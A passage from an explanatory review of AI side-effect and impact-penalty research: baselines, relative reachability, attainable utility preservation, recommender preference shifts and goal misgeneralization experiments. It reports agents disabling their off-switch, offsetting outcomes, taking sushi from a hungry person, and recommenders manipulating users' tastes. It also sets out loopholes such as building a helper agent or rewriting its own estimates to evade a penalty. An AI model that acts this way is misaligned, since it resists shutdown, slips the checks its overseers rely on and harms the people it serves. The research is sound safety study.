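These delays may be acceptable for a model that labels photographs or recommends films, but not if the first mistake is irreversible, as when Armstrong's AI replaces people with robots. A performance test can only be done after the outcomes occur, whereas a distribution-shift penalty applies to the outcomes an agent predicts, so it can deter an action before the agent takes it. A check for disagreement between readings can do the same.

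Performance tests also depend on the right measure of performance. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, the cars that blocked the on-ramps did well on average speed, so a test based on speed would have missed the problem. A test based on commute times would have detected it, but the designers would first have had to realise that they cared about commute times. For an agent with an incomplete reward, the "correct answers" must therefore come from people who judge the outcomes themselves and notice what the reward left out.

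Designers could also separate departures the agent caused, such as the robots it built, from those that would have happened anyway, such as the arrival of the new year.

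## Can the penalty count only the changes that the agent causes?

Impact measures are meant to penalize only the changes that the agent causes. They compare the present with a baseline instead of the training data. In most versions, the baseline is an estimate of how the world would have been if the agent had done nothing. The agent then loses no reward when a new year begins, or when a stranger unlike anyone in the training set arrives, if the stranger would have come anyway. It loses a lot of reward if it replaces people with robots, even if robots were common in training.

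Designers have to choose the baseline and how to measure the current state's distance from it. In experiments, poor choices have produced agents that take food away from people, or that rescue an object and then destroy it.

### The world with the AI switched off

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline depends on whether the start signal reaches the AI. Write X for the signal getting through and ¬X for its failure. Physically, the two cases differ in the positions of countless particles, and the differences spread with time, so a penalty on every difference would apply whatever the AI did. This is why they use coarse variables. With V(w) as the values of those variables in a possible world w, they define

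impact = max |P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X)|

This measure is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of variable values. It leaves out variables tied directly to the switch, such as the AI's electricity use. On the full description of the world, KL divergence would be infinite, because "the AI is on" has probability zero in the baseline.

The formula uses probabilities so that the AI is not penalized for accidents. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. It serves him apricots instead of biscuits, which leads him to vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but almost anything could have changed the result of such a close election. If the AI couldn't predict the effect of the apricots, serving them barely changed either candidate's chances, so the impact is low. An AI that could predict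 the effect would incur a penalty.

Taking the maximum can give a small penalty to an AI that changes everything, if the change is spread over many combinations. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely with the AI off, and switching it on moves all the probability evenly to a million different ones. No combination's probability changes by more than one in a million. An AI that raises one combination's probability to 1% gets a penalty about ten thousand times larger. Adding up all the differences would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of their formula.

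They also suggest two measures that don't compare lists of variables. The first is how much X changes the expected value of many different utility functions, including, with luck, some close to what people care about. The second is how much data about the world, perhaps 50 years later, an ideal observer would need to work out whether the AI had ever been on.

### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several baselines on simulated agents. At each step the agent receives

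r − β · d

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the present state and the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Two of their grid worlds contain a conveyor belt that moves one square after each of the agent's actions. In one, the belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. It should leave the sushi alone. In the other, a vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The agent should take the vase off and leave it off.

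The table shows the incentives each baseline gives the agent when the distance measure counts options that are lost or take longer to reach.

| Baseline | The present is compared with | Sushi | Vase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Takes it from the person | Rescues it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves it alone | Rescues it, then puts it back to break |
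| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaves it alone | Rescues it |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for natural changes and for what other people do. Even the movement of a clock's hands counts as a departure. If a person eats a dish of sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent avoids the penalty by removing the dish before the person eats it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Armstrong's penalty on log Q has a similar fault whenever people do something that never happened in training.

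The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere, because the person eats the sushi in both worlds. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline. Suppose the agent loses one point for each step with this departure, an episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent takes the vase off at step 3. If it then leaves the vase there, it loses 18 points and ends with 32. If it puts the vase back and loses only three points, it ends with 47. Collecting the reward for an action and then undoing its effect is called offsetting. A medical agent with this baseline would have a reason to cure a patient, collect the reward and then let the patient die.

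*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It loses one point, only once, for taking the vase off, which leaves 49. After that, the vase stays intact if the agent does nothing, so the agent would lose another point for putting it back. The baseline also adjusts to other people's reactions. If someone moves a chair because of what the agent did, the moved chair becomes part of the baseline for the agent's next action.

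### Effects that come later

Ignoring the agent's past actions also causes a problem. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the fall is part of the baseline, so the agent avoids the penalty. Designers deal with this by simulating what would happen next if the agent did nothing more, once from the state after its action and once from the state it would have been in without that action. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalized for dropping it.

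Even this doesn't cover every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open its front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The stepwise baseline therefore gives the agent no reason to close the door, whereas the inaction baseline does, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home with the door shut.

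Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, but a desirable one, because the draught is only a by-product of going to the store. The intact vase is the purpose of the rescue, so the agent should not undo it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and using the task reward to make this distinction. For the rescue, they would reward the agent in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. If that reward is 3 points per step and the penalty is 1, the agent gains 2 points per step by leaving the vase off the belt.

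This seems better than a baseline that forgets, but it relies more on the reward, and the penalty exists because the reward is incomplete. Designers would only need to describe success, which is easier than listing everything that could go wrong.

### How large is a change?

Early safety methods checked only whether an agent could return to its starting state. By that test, breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one, since neither is reversible. Once the task requires one irreversible action, the agent has no reason to avoid others.

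The 2018 paper proposed relative reachability instead. It averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach:

d = (1/N) · Σ max(B(s) − A(s), 0)

Here N is the number of states, A(s) is how reachable state s is from the present, and B(s) is how reachable it is from the baseline. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already in it and 0 if the agent can never reach it. In the discounted version, reachability falls with each step needed to get to the state. In the undiscounted version, it is 1 for any state the agent can reach with certainty.

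Suppose an agent in a room of vases can break them but not mend them. If we ignore the agent's position, each broken vase halves the number of arrangements it can still bring about. Without discounting, breaking one vase gives a penalty of 0.5, breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999. So relative reachability distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking two, but barely distinguishes breaking ten from breaking a hundred. An agent that has already done a lot of damage therefore gets little extra penalty for doing more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from people, which could reduce this problem but would bring human values into the measure.

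They tested it in a third grid world, where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Both moves make the exact starting state unreachable, so the older test gave the maximum penalty either way, and the agent took the shorter route. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route, because a box in a corner rules out more future states.

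The conveyor belt results mostly matched the table. One exception is that the inaction baseline causes no offsetting if the measure ignores delays and counts only options that are lost for good. The agent could always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off adds no penalty for the agent to undo.

The way the team chose β makes the results look better than they should. For each penalty and environment, they tried eight values and kept the one that scored highest on a hidden measure of what the designers actually wanted. Designers who could compute that measure would need a penalty less. The experiments show that a good β exists in these environments, but not that designers could find it without knowing the true reward.

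### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designers give it a set of auxiliary reward functions, which it isn't trying to maximise. Write V(i, a) for the most it could go on to earn under auxiliary reward i after action a, and V(i, 0) for the same quantity after doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward is

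R − λ · Σ |V(i, a) − V(i, 0)| / Σ V(i, 0)

with λ as the weight of the penalty. For example, suppose there are two auxiliary rewards and the agent could earn 10 on each. Breaking a vase reduces the first to 4 and doesn't affect the second. The ratio is 6/20 = 0.3, and at λ = 0.67, the weight used in most of the experiments, the agent loses 0.2 points.

The idea is that most goals share some requirements. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and damaged equipment hinders every goal that needs the equipment. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers forgot to specify. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, usually 30 of them, and found that even five were enough to prevent side effects in these small worlds.

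The table lists the unwanted behaviour of several agents in five grid worlds.

| Agent | Traps a crate in a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables its off-switch | Puts a rescued vase back | Blocks a pallet on its way to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | No | No | No | No | No |
| AUP, inaction | No | No | No | Yes | No |
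| AUP, starting state | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The "losses only" version ignores any increase in what the agent could achieve. The reason to penalise increases, even though nobody objects to an agent becoming better at the right goal, is that the agent might disable its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it could achieve, and a measure that counts only losses doesn't discourage this. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

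Counting gains makes the agent less useful, though, because many worthwhile actions give someone new options. The scaling can also stop the agent from finishing its work. In these worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. It can then no longer earn any of the auxiliary rewards, so the ratio is 1 and the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is greater than 1, this reward is negative, and the agent never reaches the goal.

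All the penalised agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. A version that learned by trial and error, without such a model, disabled the off-switch because the effects of doing so came too late for a one-step comparison to detect.

In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells survive, spread or die out according to fixed rules, and an agent can easily wreck patterns that have nothing to do with its task. With a single auxiliary reward, AUP agents avoided many of these side effects and still completed their tasks. SafeLife is much more complicated than a five-by-five room, but it is still a simulation with no people in it.

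### Rewards for possible future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects can matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. They therefore give the agent extra reward based on how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen future task, where each task is to reach a particular state.

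Without a baseline, this leads straight back to interference. A future task might involve the sushi, so the agent keeps it from the hungry person. The paper's solution is to imagine a second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, for the same length of time. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the reward arrives only when both have finished. In a world without randomness, a task that takes our agent n steps and the second agent m steps contributes

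γ^max(n, m)

where γ is a discount factor below one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a task requires an intact vase. If the second agent could finish it in three steps but ours has broken the vase, our agent gets 0 instead of 0.73. For a task that requires the sushi, the second agent can never finish, because by then the person has eaten it. Our agent gets 0 whether or not it took the dish, so it has no reason to take it.

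Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without randomness, this extra reward never gives an agent a reason to depart from the default policy. In such a world, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so the paper mainly contributes a clearer justification and a definition of interference that allows a proof.

In the experiments, an agent with no extra reward broke the vase and trapped the box. An agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state left the vase intact but trapped the box. The future-task agent without a baseline avoided both side effects but took the sushi in every episode. With the baseline, it avoided all three faults. In a version of the puzzle game Sokoban with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural network that estimated the values instead was less reliable. With the baseline, it took the sushi in about 5% of episodes,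 broke the vase in about 12% and trapped roughly one of the three boxes per episode.

The team chose the penalty's weight more realistically than in the 2018 paper. They used the largest weight that still let the agent complete its current task, which designers can check without knowing the true reward. This rule doesn't guarantee that the weight is large enough to prevent harm.

These methods and results date from 2018 to 2020. They show that particular choices create or remove particular incentives in worlds simple enough to calculate. They provide much less evidence about an agent that has to estimate what would have happened in a hospital or a city.

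### Changes in what people want

A recommender can get more clicks by finding what its users like, or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to supply. In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike drew attention to the incentives a learning system can have to shift its own input distribution in this way. These incentives can be hard to notice. A recommender scored only on the next click gains nothing from changing its users. But if an outer process compares several recommenders over a few weeks and copies the most successful, it can favour one that happened to make its users more predictable.

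Carroll and colleagues (2022) distinguish natural shifts in preferences from those that a recommender induces. Suppose 20% of the videos a person chooses are about politics. Over a year, an election would raise that share to 30% without the recommender, but with the recommender it rises to 70%. A starting-state baseline counts the whole increase of 50 percentage points, so the recommender would have a reason to suppress the natural growth in interest. An inaction baseline counts only the 40 points that the recommender added.

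To estimate this, they trained a model of users on records of past interactions to predict how preferences would change under recommenders not yet deployed. In simulations, a recommender that kept shifts within a range considered safe avoided manipulation and still held users' attention. Like the forecasts of changing tastes discussed earlier, this method depends on what the records cover. If every past recommender promoted the same kind of video, the records can't show what users would have chosen without that promotion.

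The phrase "without the recommender" is also unclear. The user might see videos in date order, see them at random, or stop using the app. If the likely alternative is a rival app that would have raised the share to 65%, the induced shift is only 5 points. That may be a correct estimate of how much difference the recommender made, but it would be a poor excuse for what the recommender did.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer another approach, which they call path-specific objectives. Designers remove the reward the agent would get from changing people, instead of penalising it for changing them. The designers draw a diagram of causes and effects, mark part of the world as delicate, and count only the reward that reaches the agent by paths that don't go through that part.

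Suppose, with invented numbers, that feed A gets 60 clicks from a user's existing tastes and another 30 by changing them, while feed B gets 70 clicks and leaves tastes alone. An agent trained in the ordinary way chooses A, by 90 to 70. If tastes are treated as the delicate part, the 30 clicks don't count, and the agent chooses B, by 70 to 60. Suppose feed C gets 75 clicks from existing tastes but also makes people miserable. The agent chooses C for its clicks and has no motive to avoid the misery, whereas an impact penalty could count the misery as a departure from the baseline.

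The method also requires designers to know in advance which part of the world is delicate. It suits a danger they can name, such as manipulation, but can't replace a penalty meant to cover features they forgot.

### When changing the world is the task

Some of the changes an agent causes are part of its task. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a language tutor has failed if its pupils end up exactly as they would have been without it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the aim of low impact as getting an agent to do its task and "nothing else". A penalty on every change the agent causes also penalizes doing the task, so designers need some way to exempt the changes that the task requires.

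The simplest option is to give the penalty a moderate weight. The agent will then break eggs to make an omelette, because the large reward outweighs the penalty, but it won't break a vase to save a few seconds. This works when useful changes earn much more reward than harmful shortcuts do. The agent would still take a harmful shortcut to a very large reward. Armstrong and Levinstein partly address this by capping the task reward but not the penalty.

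They considered starting with a very large penalty weight and reducing it until the AI does something useful, but they doubted that this would be safe. As in the earlier example with the robots, one small reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to doing harm. There might also be no weight that makes the AI both useful and safe. People would talk about anything remarkable that the AI did, and the news could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. The AI could foresee some of this, so even a modest success might count as a large impact.

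Another of their suggestions is to compare only worlds in which the intended result occurs. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random device would make the choice if the AI were off. If the chosen stock outperforms the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares worlds with the AI on and off, but only those in which the owners make that announcement. Success is then common to both sides, so the penalty counts only other differences, such as the effects of manipulating the market. This requires the announcement to be reasonably likely without the AI. The stock example meets that requirement because a random pick is right once in 1,000 times, but a cure for cancer does not, because a random device would practically never produce one.

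Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way for two low-impact AIs to produce a large effect together. An asteroid is approaching, and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. Each AI supplies one coordinate, and its objective covers only the case where the other AI is off. In that case the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has almost no impact. But both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe the other. It also requires designers to know exactly which large effect they want.

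### Changes that the agent ought to prevent

The opposite problem arises when people would want the agent to stop a natural change. If a fire will destroy a house unless the agent acts, the inaction baseline includes the destroyed house, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it burn. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent is penalized for putting out the fire. The reward for saving the house must then be large enough to make up for the penalty, and an incomplete reward function may not include any reward for putting out fires.

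Krakovna and colleagues reply that a baseline describes what happens by default and isn't meant to be safe or good. It is used to exclude outcomes that the agent didn't cause. That seems right for a penalty on side effects, which can't also serve as a list of duties. But an agent often has duties towards the people it works with. A nurse who watches a patient choke without helping has failed the patient, and a penalty that applied only to a robot's actions wouldn't penalize the robot for doing the same.

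Doing nothing can be dangerous. If an agent driving along a winding road stopped steering, the car would crash and the passenger's coffee would spill. With a stepwise baseline, the agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling the coffee. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer a default such as following the road, but they note that it is hard to define one that works for every task. A trusted driver's behaviour could provide it, but the baseline would then be a reference policy, which has its own problems.

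### What would have happened otherwise

A baseline that depends on inaction also requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which nobody can observe once the agent has acted. In most of the grid-world experiments, the designers supplied the answer with a simulator. A real agent has to predict it. If its model leaves out the fumes from its own motor, it will predict that people would have fallen ill anyway, and it will receive no penalty for the illness.

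Chance makes the question harder. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. In a baseline averaged over both possibilities, the vase has a 90% chance of being intact, so when the person is about to knock it over, the agent can reduce its penalty by getting in the way. The designers want to compare against the same episode with the same chance events, but without the agent. In a simulator, they can run the episode again with the same random numbers. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this anywhere else.

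People also react to the agent's absence. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the start signal failed, the AI's owners would probably try again. The baseline would then contain the same AI a few minutes later, and whatever it did would look normal. They propose having the AI ignore that second attempt, but this makes the baseline a world that its owners wouldn't allow to continue.

The agent also calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI able to rewrite itself might change those estimates or how it processes the data used to make them. They also note that many AIs could each have a low impact but together have a high one. If a thousand trading programs each move a price by a hundredth of a percent in the same direction, the price moves by about 10%, even though each program can correctly calculate that its own share is tiny.

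Armstrong later argued that an agent might also get around such measures by building a second agent. AUP, for instance, measures what the first agent could achieve. If a powerful assistant does the work while the first agent's own abilities stay the same, the penalty may remain small even though the world has changed a great deal. Defenders of AUP answer that its main idea, discouraging an agent from gaining power, is sound even if a particular formula has this loophole, but their answer doesn't give designers a formula that closes it.

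### What sushi and vases mean to people

Armstrong also objected to the conveyor-belt examples. In both, an object moves along a belt and will be gone when it reaches the end. People want the sushi eaten and the vase kept whole, but nothing in how the objects move shows this. He concluded that no rule about the structure of a situation can control side effects unless the agent also has some idea of what the objects mean to people.

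A thought experiment supports him. It replaces the dish in the sushi world with a vase and the hungry person with a hard floor, but keeps the layout and the reward for reaching the goal the same. The agent should now save the vase. With an inaction baseline, it still leaves the vase alone, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. With a starting-state baseline, it saves the vase, but it would also have taken the sushi, so neither baseline gives the right behaviour in both cases.

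Krakovna and colleagues' approach partly answers this objection. In their vase world, the agent gets 50 points for rescuing the vase, while in the sushi world it gets nothing for touching the dish. The task reward encodes what people want, and the penalty only has to avoid interfering with it. This is a fair defence of what they claimed, since they never said that the penalty could identify which objects the agent should save. However, an impact measure won't protect a vase if the reward leaves it out and something other than the agent is about to break it.

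Another reply is that a measure can prevent much of the damage without encoding anyone's values. AUP's auxiliary rewards were random and did not refer to crates or people, yet the agent avoided harming either. But almost every irreversible change in those worlds was bad. Where some are good, such as breaking eggs to cook, a value-neutral measure has to forbid useful changes or allow harmful ones, unless the task reward separates them. Designers could add weights for the states that people care about, but they would then have to specify some of the values that the measure was meant to let them leave out.

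Armstrong himself suggested using training examples. If people in the data often eat sushi and seldom smash vases, an agent could learn that only the first is ordinary. Designers might then combine the two kinds of penalty, using the baseline to decide which changes the agent caused and Q to decide which of those are unusual. The combined penalty would be small for serving someone lunch and large for breaking a vase, but it would still be as large for giving someone a new medicine as for giving them an equally rare poison.

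## Can some features be exempted from the penalty?

Designers know before deployment that some features, such as the date and patients' ages, will leave their training range. They could exempt these features and keep the penalty for everything else. Armstrong suggested this as one of two repairs to his own proposal. His version could also allow features that always occurred together to occur separately. His other repair is to add positive and negative examples, such as humans and robots, so that the reward itself covers the difference and the penalty matters less. He gave no formula for either repair, so the worked examples use invented numbers.

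### Leaving out the date

Write t for the time and x for everything else in a situation. The full penalty uses log Q(t, x), which is minus infinity for any date after training. The simplest exemption adds up the probabilities over all the training dates,

Q(x) = Σ Q(t, x)

and uses log Q(x) instead. Statisticians call Q(x) a marginal distribution. This does restore the penalty. In the earlier example, high-scoring robots overtook happy humans on day 101. With the date left out, the human totals 0.93 and the robot −0.87 on that day, the same as during training.

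But the exemption also removes every norm that depends on time. Suppose a delivery robot was trained on equal numbers of day and night deliveries, and it rang the doorbell for 80% of deliveries during the day and 0.1% at night.

| Ringing the doorbell | Full score, log Q(t, x) | Time left out, log Q(x) | Given the time, log Q(x \| t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By day | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| By night | −7.6 | −0.9 | −6.9 |

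If the penalty leaves out the time, it is no higher for ringing at three in the morning than for ringing at noon. Designers can avoid this by exempting the calendar date but keeping the hour, since every hour occurred in training. But some norms depend on the date. A recommender whose penalty leaves out the date could suggest Santa hats in July with no extra penalty.

The last column shows a more careful exemption, which uses the conditional probability:

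log Q(x | t) = log Q(t, x) − log Q(t)

Conditioning the penalty on the date penalises behaviour that is unusual for its date, but not the date itself. In the same way, a penalty can score a treatment given the patient instead of scoring the patient. However, the conditional score is undefined for dates after training, so designers have to extrapolate.

Suppose the share of a clinic's appointments held by video rose steadily from 10% on day 1 of training to 50% on day 100. The estimate of the normal share on day 150 could be 30% from the training average, 50% from the last day's figure, or 70% from the trend. A video appointment would then score −1.2, −0.7 or −0.4, respectively. Using the average amounts to leaving the date out again, and the trend passes 100% around day 224. The conditional version keeps more of the original protection, but only as far as someone can forecast what will be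 normal.

### Letting two features come apart

In Armstrong's medical example, an AI is trained on typical healthy people, in whom working digestion and brain activity occur together. He would let the AI break this correlation and focus on brain activity. A person fed through a drip can live without digestion, but keeping a body digesting food with no brain activity is not a medical success.

Suppose 98% of the people in training have each of two functions, and the probability of having one without the other is 0.0001 in each direction. The standard way to decorrelate two features is to treat them as independent and multiply their separate probabilities.

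| State of the patient | Q in training | log Q | Q if independent | log Q if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain activity and digestion | 0.9799 | −0.02 | 0.9604 | −0.04 |
| Brain activity only | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 0.0196 | −3.9 |
| Digestion only | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 0.0196 | −3.9 |
| Neither | 0.0199 | −3.9 | 0.0004 | −7.8 |

Treating the two functions as independent reduces the penalty on the living patient without digestion and on the digesting body by the same amount. It also doubles the penalty on a patient with neither function, because unrelated functions would be unlikely to fail together.

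These differences can change what the agent does. Suppose an operation would save a patient's brain activity but end digestion, and both would stop without it. The reward is 1 for brain activity and 0 otherwise, and the penalty weight is 0.3. Under the original penalty, operating scores −1.76 and letting the patient die scores −1.18, so the agent lets the patient die. If the penalty treats the features as independent, operating scores −0.18 and letting the patient die scores −2.35, so the agent operates.

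Suppose the reward had come to depend on digestion instead, which would have fitted the training data equally well. By the same arithmetic, the exemption leads the agent to keep digestion going in a body without brain activity. The original penalty would have deterred that. So this exemption is useful only if the reward already identifies the function that matters.

Designers who know which feature matters could leave digestion out of the penalty and score brain activity alone. The living patient without digestion then scores −0.02 and the digesting body −3.9. But if the reward ignores digestion too, the agent loses nothing by destroying a healthy patient's digestion. A penalty that treated the features as independent would still have subtracted 3.9 points for that, before weighting.

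In practice, digestion and brain activity each involve many features. Armstrong would use labelled examples to identify a cluster of features for each, then stop penalizing cases where one cluster appears without the other. This only works if the clusters are right. For example, a patient without digestion doesn't eat meals either, and if meals are in neither cluster, "brain activity but no meals" is as improbable as before and is still penalized.

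### What the extra freedom lets through

In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns what curing cancer means from successfully treated patients, who recovered and lived longer but also complained about pain and paid more taxes. If 95% of them complained, a recovery without complaints scores −3.0 and one with complaints scores −0.05, so at a penalty weight of 0.1 the agent gains about 0.29 points when a recovering patient complains. Armstrong would decorrelate the unwanted features from the recovery. That removes the incentive to cause pain, but the records track complaints, which an agent can reduce either by relieving pain or by sedating patients until they can't complain. The exemption is therefore safe only as long as the penalty still covers alertness.

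His taxi example shows why designers would want exemptions. A self-driving taxi learns from recordings of trips to the airport, in which every passenger survived and every car was yellow. Nothing in the recordings makes survival more important than colour. Suppose the estimate of Q gives a probability of one in 10,000 to a trip in which the passenger dies, and the same to a trip in a blue car. The expected penalty is then about 9.2 for sending a blue car in good order and 0.5 for sending a yellow one with a 5% chance of a fatal brake failure, so the agent sends the yellow car. If colour were exempt from the penalty, it would send the blue one.

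Armstrong would also exempt speed, so that the taxi could outperform the human drivers it learned from, while keeping accidents and speeding tickets at their training levels. This works only if the AI has a feature for passenger survival, and he points out that the AI has no particular reason to develop one.

He warned that more degrees of freedom create more ways for errors to happen. If ten yes-or-no features always agreed in training, only two combinations are familiar, and letting all ten vary freely allows 1,022 more. Even one exemption can be enough to allow an error. Armstrong's project proposal *Immobile AI makes a move*, which reports no results, imagines an agent that trains while fixed in place, earning reward for using a laser to move black cubes to the bottom right of its field of view, and later becomes able to walk. Its old reward could then mean that it should return to its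 original spot and carry on as before, or that it only has to turn its head so that a cube moves towards the bottom right of its view. A penalty that included the agent's position and viewing angle would favour the first reading, and exempting those features would remove the obstacle to the second.

### A separate limit for each kind of change

An exemption is all or nothing, but experts often have a rough idea of how far a feature will shift. *Factored DRO* (Mu, Chandak and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that uses such estimates in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case result over a set of possible shifts. This prepares the agent for change, whereas a penalty discourages it from leaving the training distribution.

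Their motivating case is a campaign that sends letters to encourage people to vote. The make-up of a district can change, and so can the effect of a letter on each kind of person. Users set a separate limit on each change, measured by KL divergence. A limit of 0.15 on the change in make-up would allow the 95/5 town from the earlier example to become 80/20. The team expected most of the change to be in the population, so in the main experiments they set the limit on the change in the letter's effect at 0.001, which lets a 50% success rate fall only to about 47.8%.

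The method beat three alternatives in a simulation, on an image-labelling dataset, and on records of a real voting trial, where the policy learned from one city and was tested on others. In the simulation, the team kept the same limit for their own method throughout but gave two of the competitors the best setting for each test population, which favoured the competitors. One competitor used a shared limit for both kinds of change. With yes-or-no rewards, it learned much the same policy as a method with no protection, because in its worst case the whole limit could go towards making rewards worse, which increased the weight of every failure equally.

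On populations close to the training one, the robust policy did worse than an ordinary policy. Mu and colleagues also concede that the limits are hard to choose. They suggest taking them from similar datasets, or showing a person the worst-case population and asking whether it is realistic. Designers could check an exemption the same way, by looking at the strangest situations it would allow. The method can't cover something wholly new, such as a date after training, because no finite limit on KL divergence includes it.

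### Adding examples instead

Armstrong's other fix improves the reward instead of listing exemptions. Training the reward on examples of robots labelled as failures can stop it from counting robots as happy humans.

The added examples also weaken the penalty. If 5% of the training scenes now contain robots, their log Q rises from −20.7 to −3.0, and at a weight of 0.1 the penalty falls from about 2.1 points to 0.3. This is harmless if the reward correctly gives robots zero. But if the reward mistakenly gives a new model of robot 1.3, that robot would total 1.0 after the penalty and beat the happy human's 0.93. The old penalty would have lowered its total to −0.8. Designers could prevent this by estimating Q from the positive examples only.

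Some evidence on how many examples a reward needs comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges monsters to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to miss it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

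A maze was harder. The agents had learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been, and they kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that including too few examples of the rare levels may not stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 on each level, and the coin is out of place in 1% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can produce that agent. The paper's remedy is to keep generating the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In theory this rules out the wrong goal, and in the paper's grid worlds it worked better than random levels, though not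 every time. The method assumes a reliable reward in the rare levels, which a designer with an incomplete reward lacks.

Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded, tried to manage without new labels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 *CoinRun* levels with the coin in random places, without any reward information. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these levels with the original training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent then pursued the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at an example of each and said which was correct. The team tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

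| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Moves right at random | 55.5 |
| Standard training | 59.1 |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4 |
| ACE, one human answer | 71.7 |

This is the closest anyone has come to testing Armstrong's idea of resolving a splintered reward with a single question. The gain is moderate, since the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it. Some of the best agent's advantage may come from its 100,000 steps of practice on the new kind of level, although the standard agent had trained for 200 million steps on the old kind. According to Fortune (2023), Armstrong saw good progress with half as many exploratory levels, and the company's goal was an agent that works out the right objective the first time it meets something unfamiliar.

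The timing of the examples may matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. When offered 276 different pairs of objects, these agents still favoured features of their first goal, even ones that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

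If that result carries over, designers should mix the robots into the training data from the start. An AI that had already learned to value smiles might learn little about being human from later examples in which smiles still mattered. But the mazes are a toy setting, and in this part of the study the agents saw only one object at a time and no negative examples.

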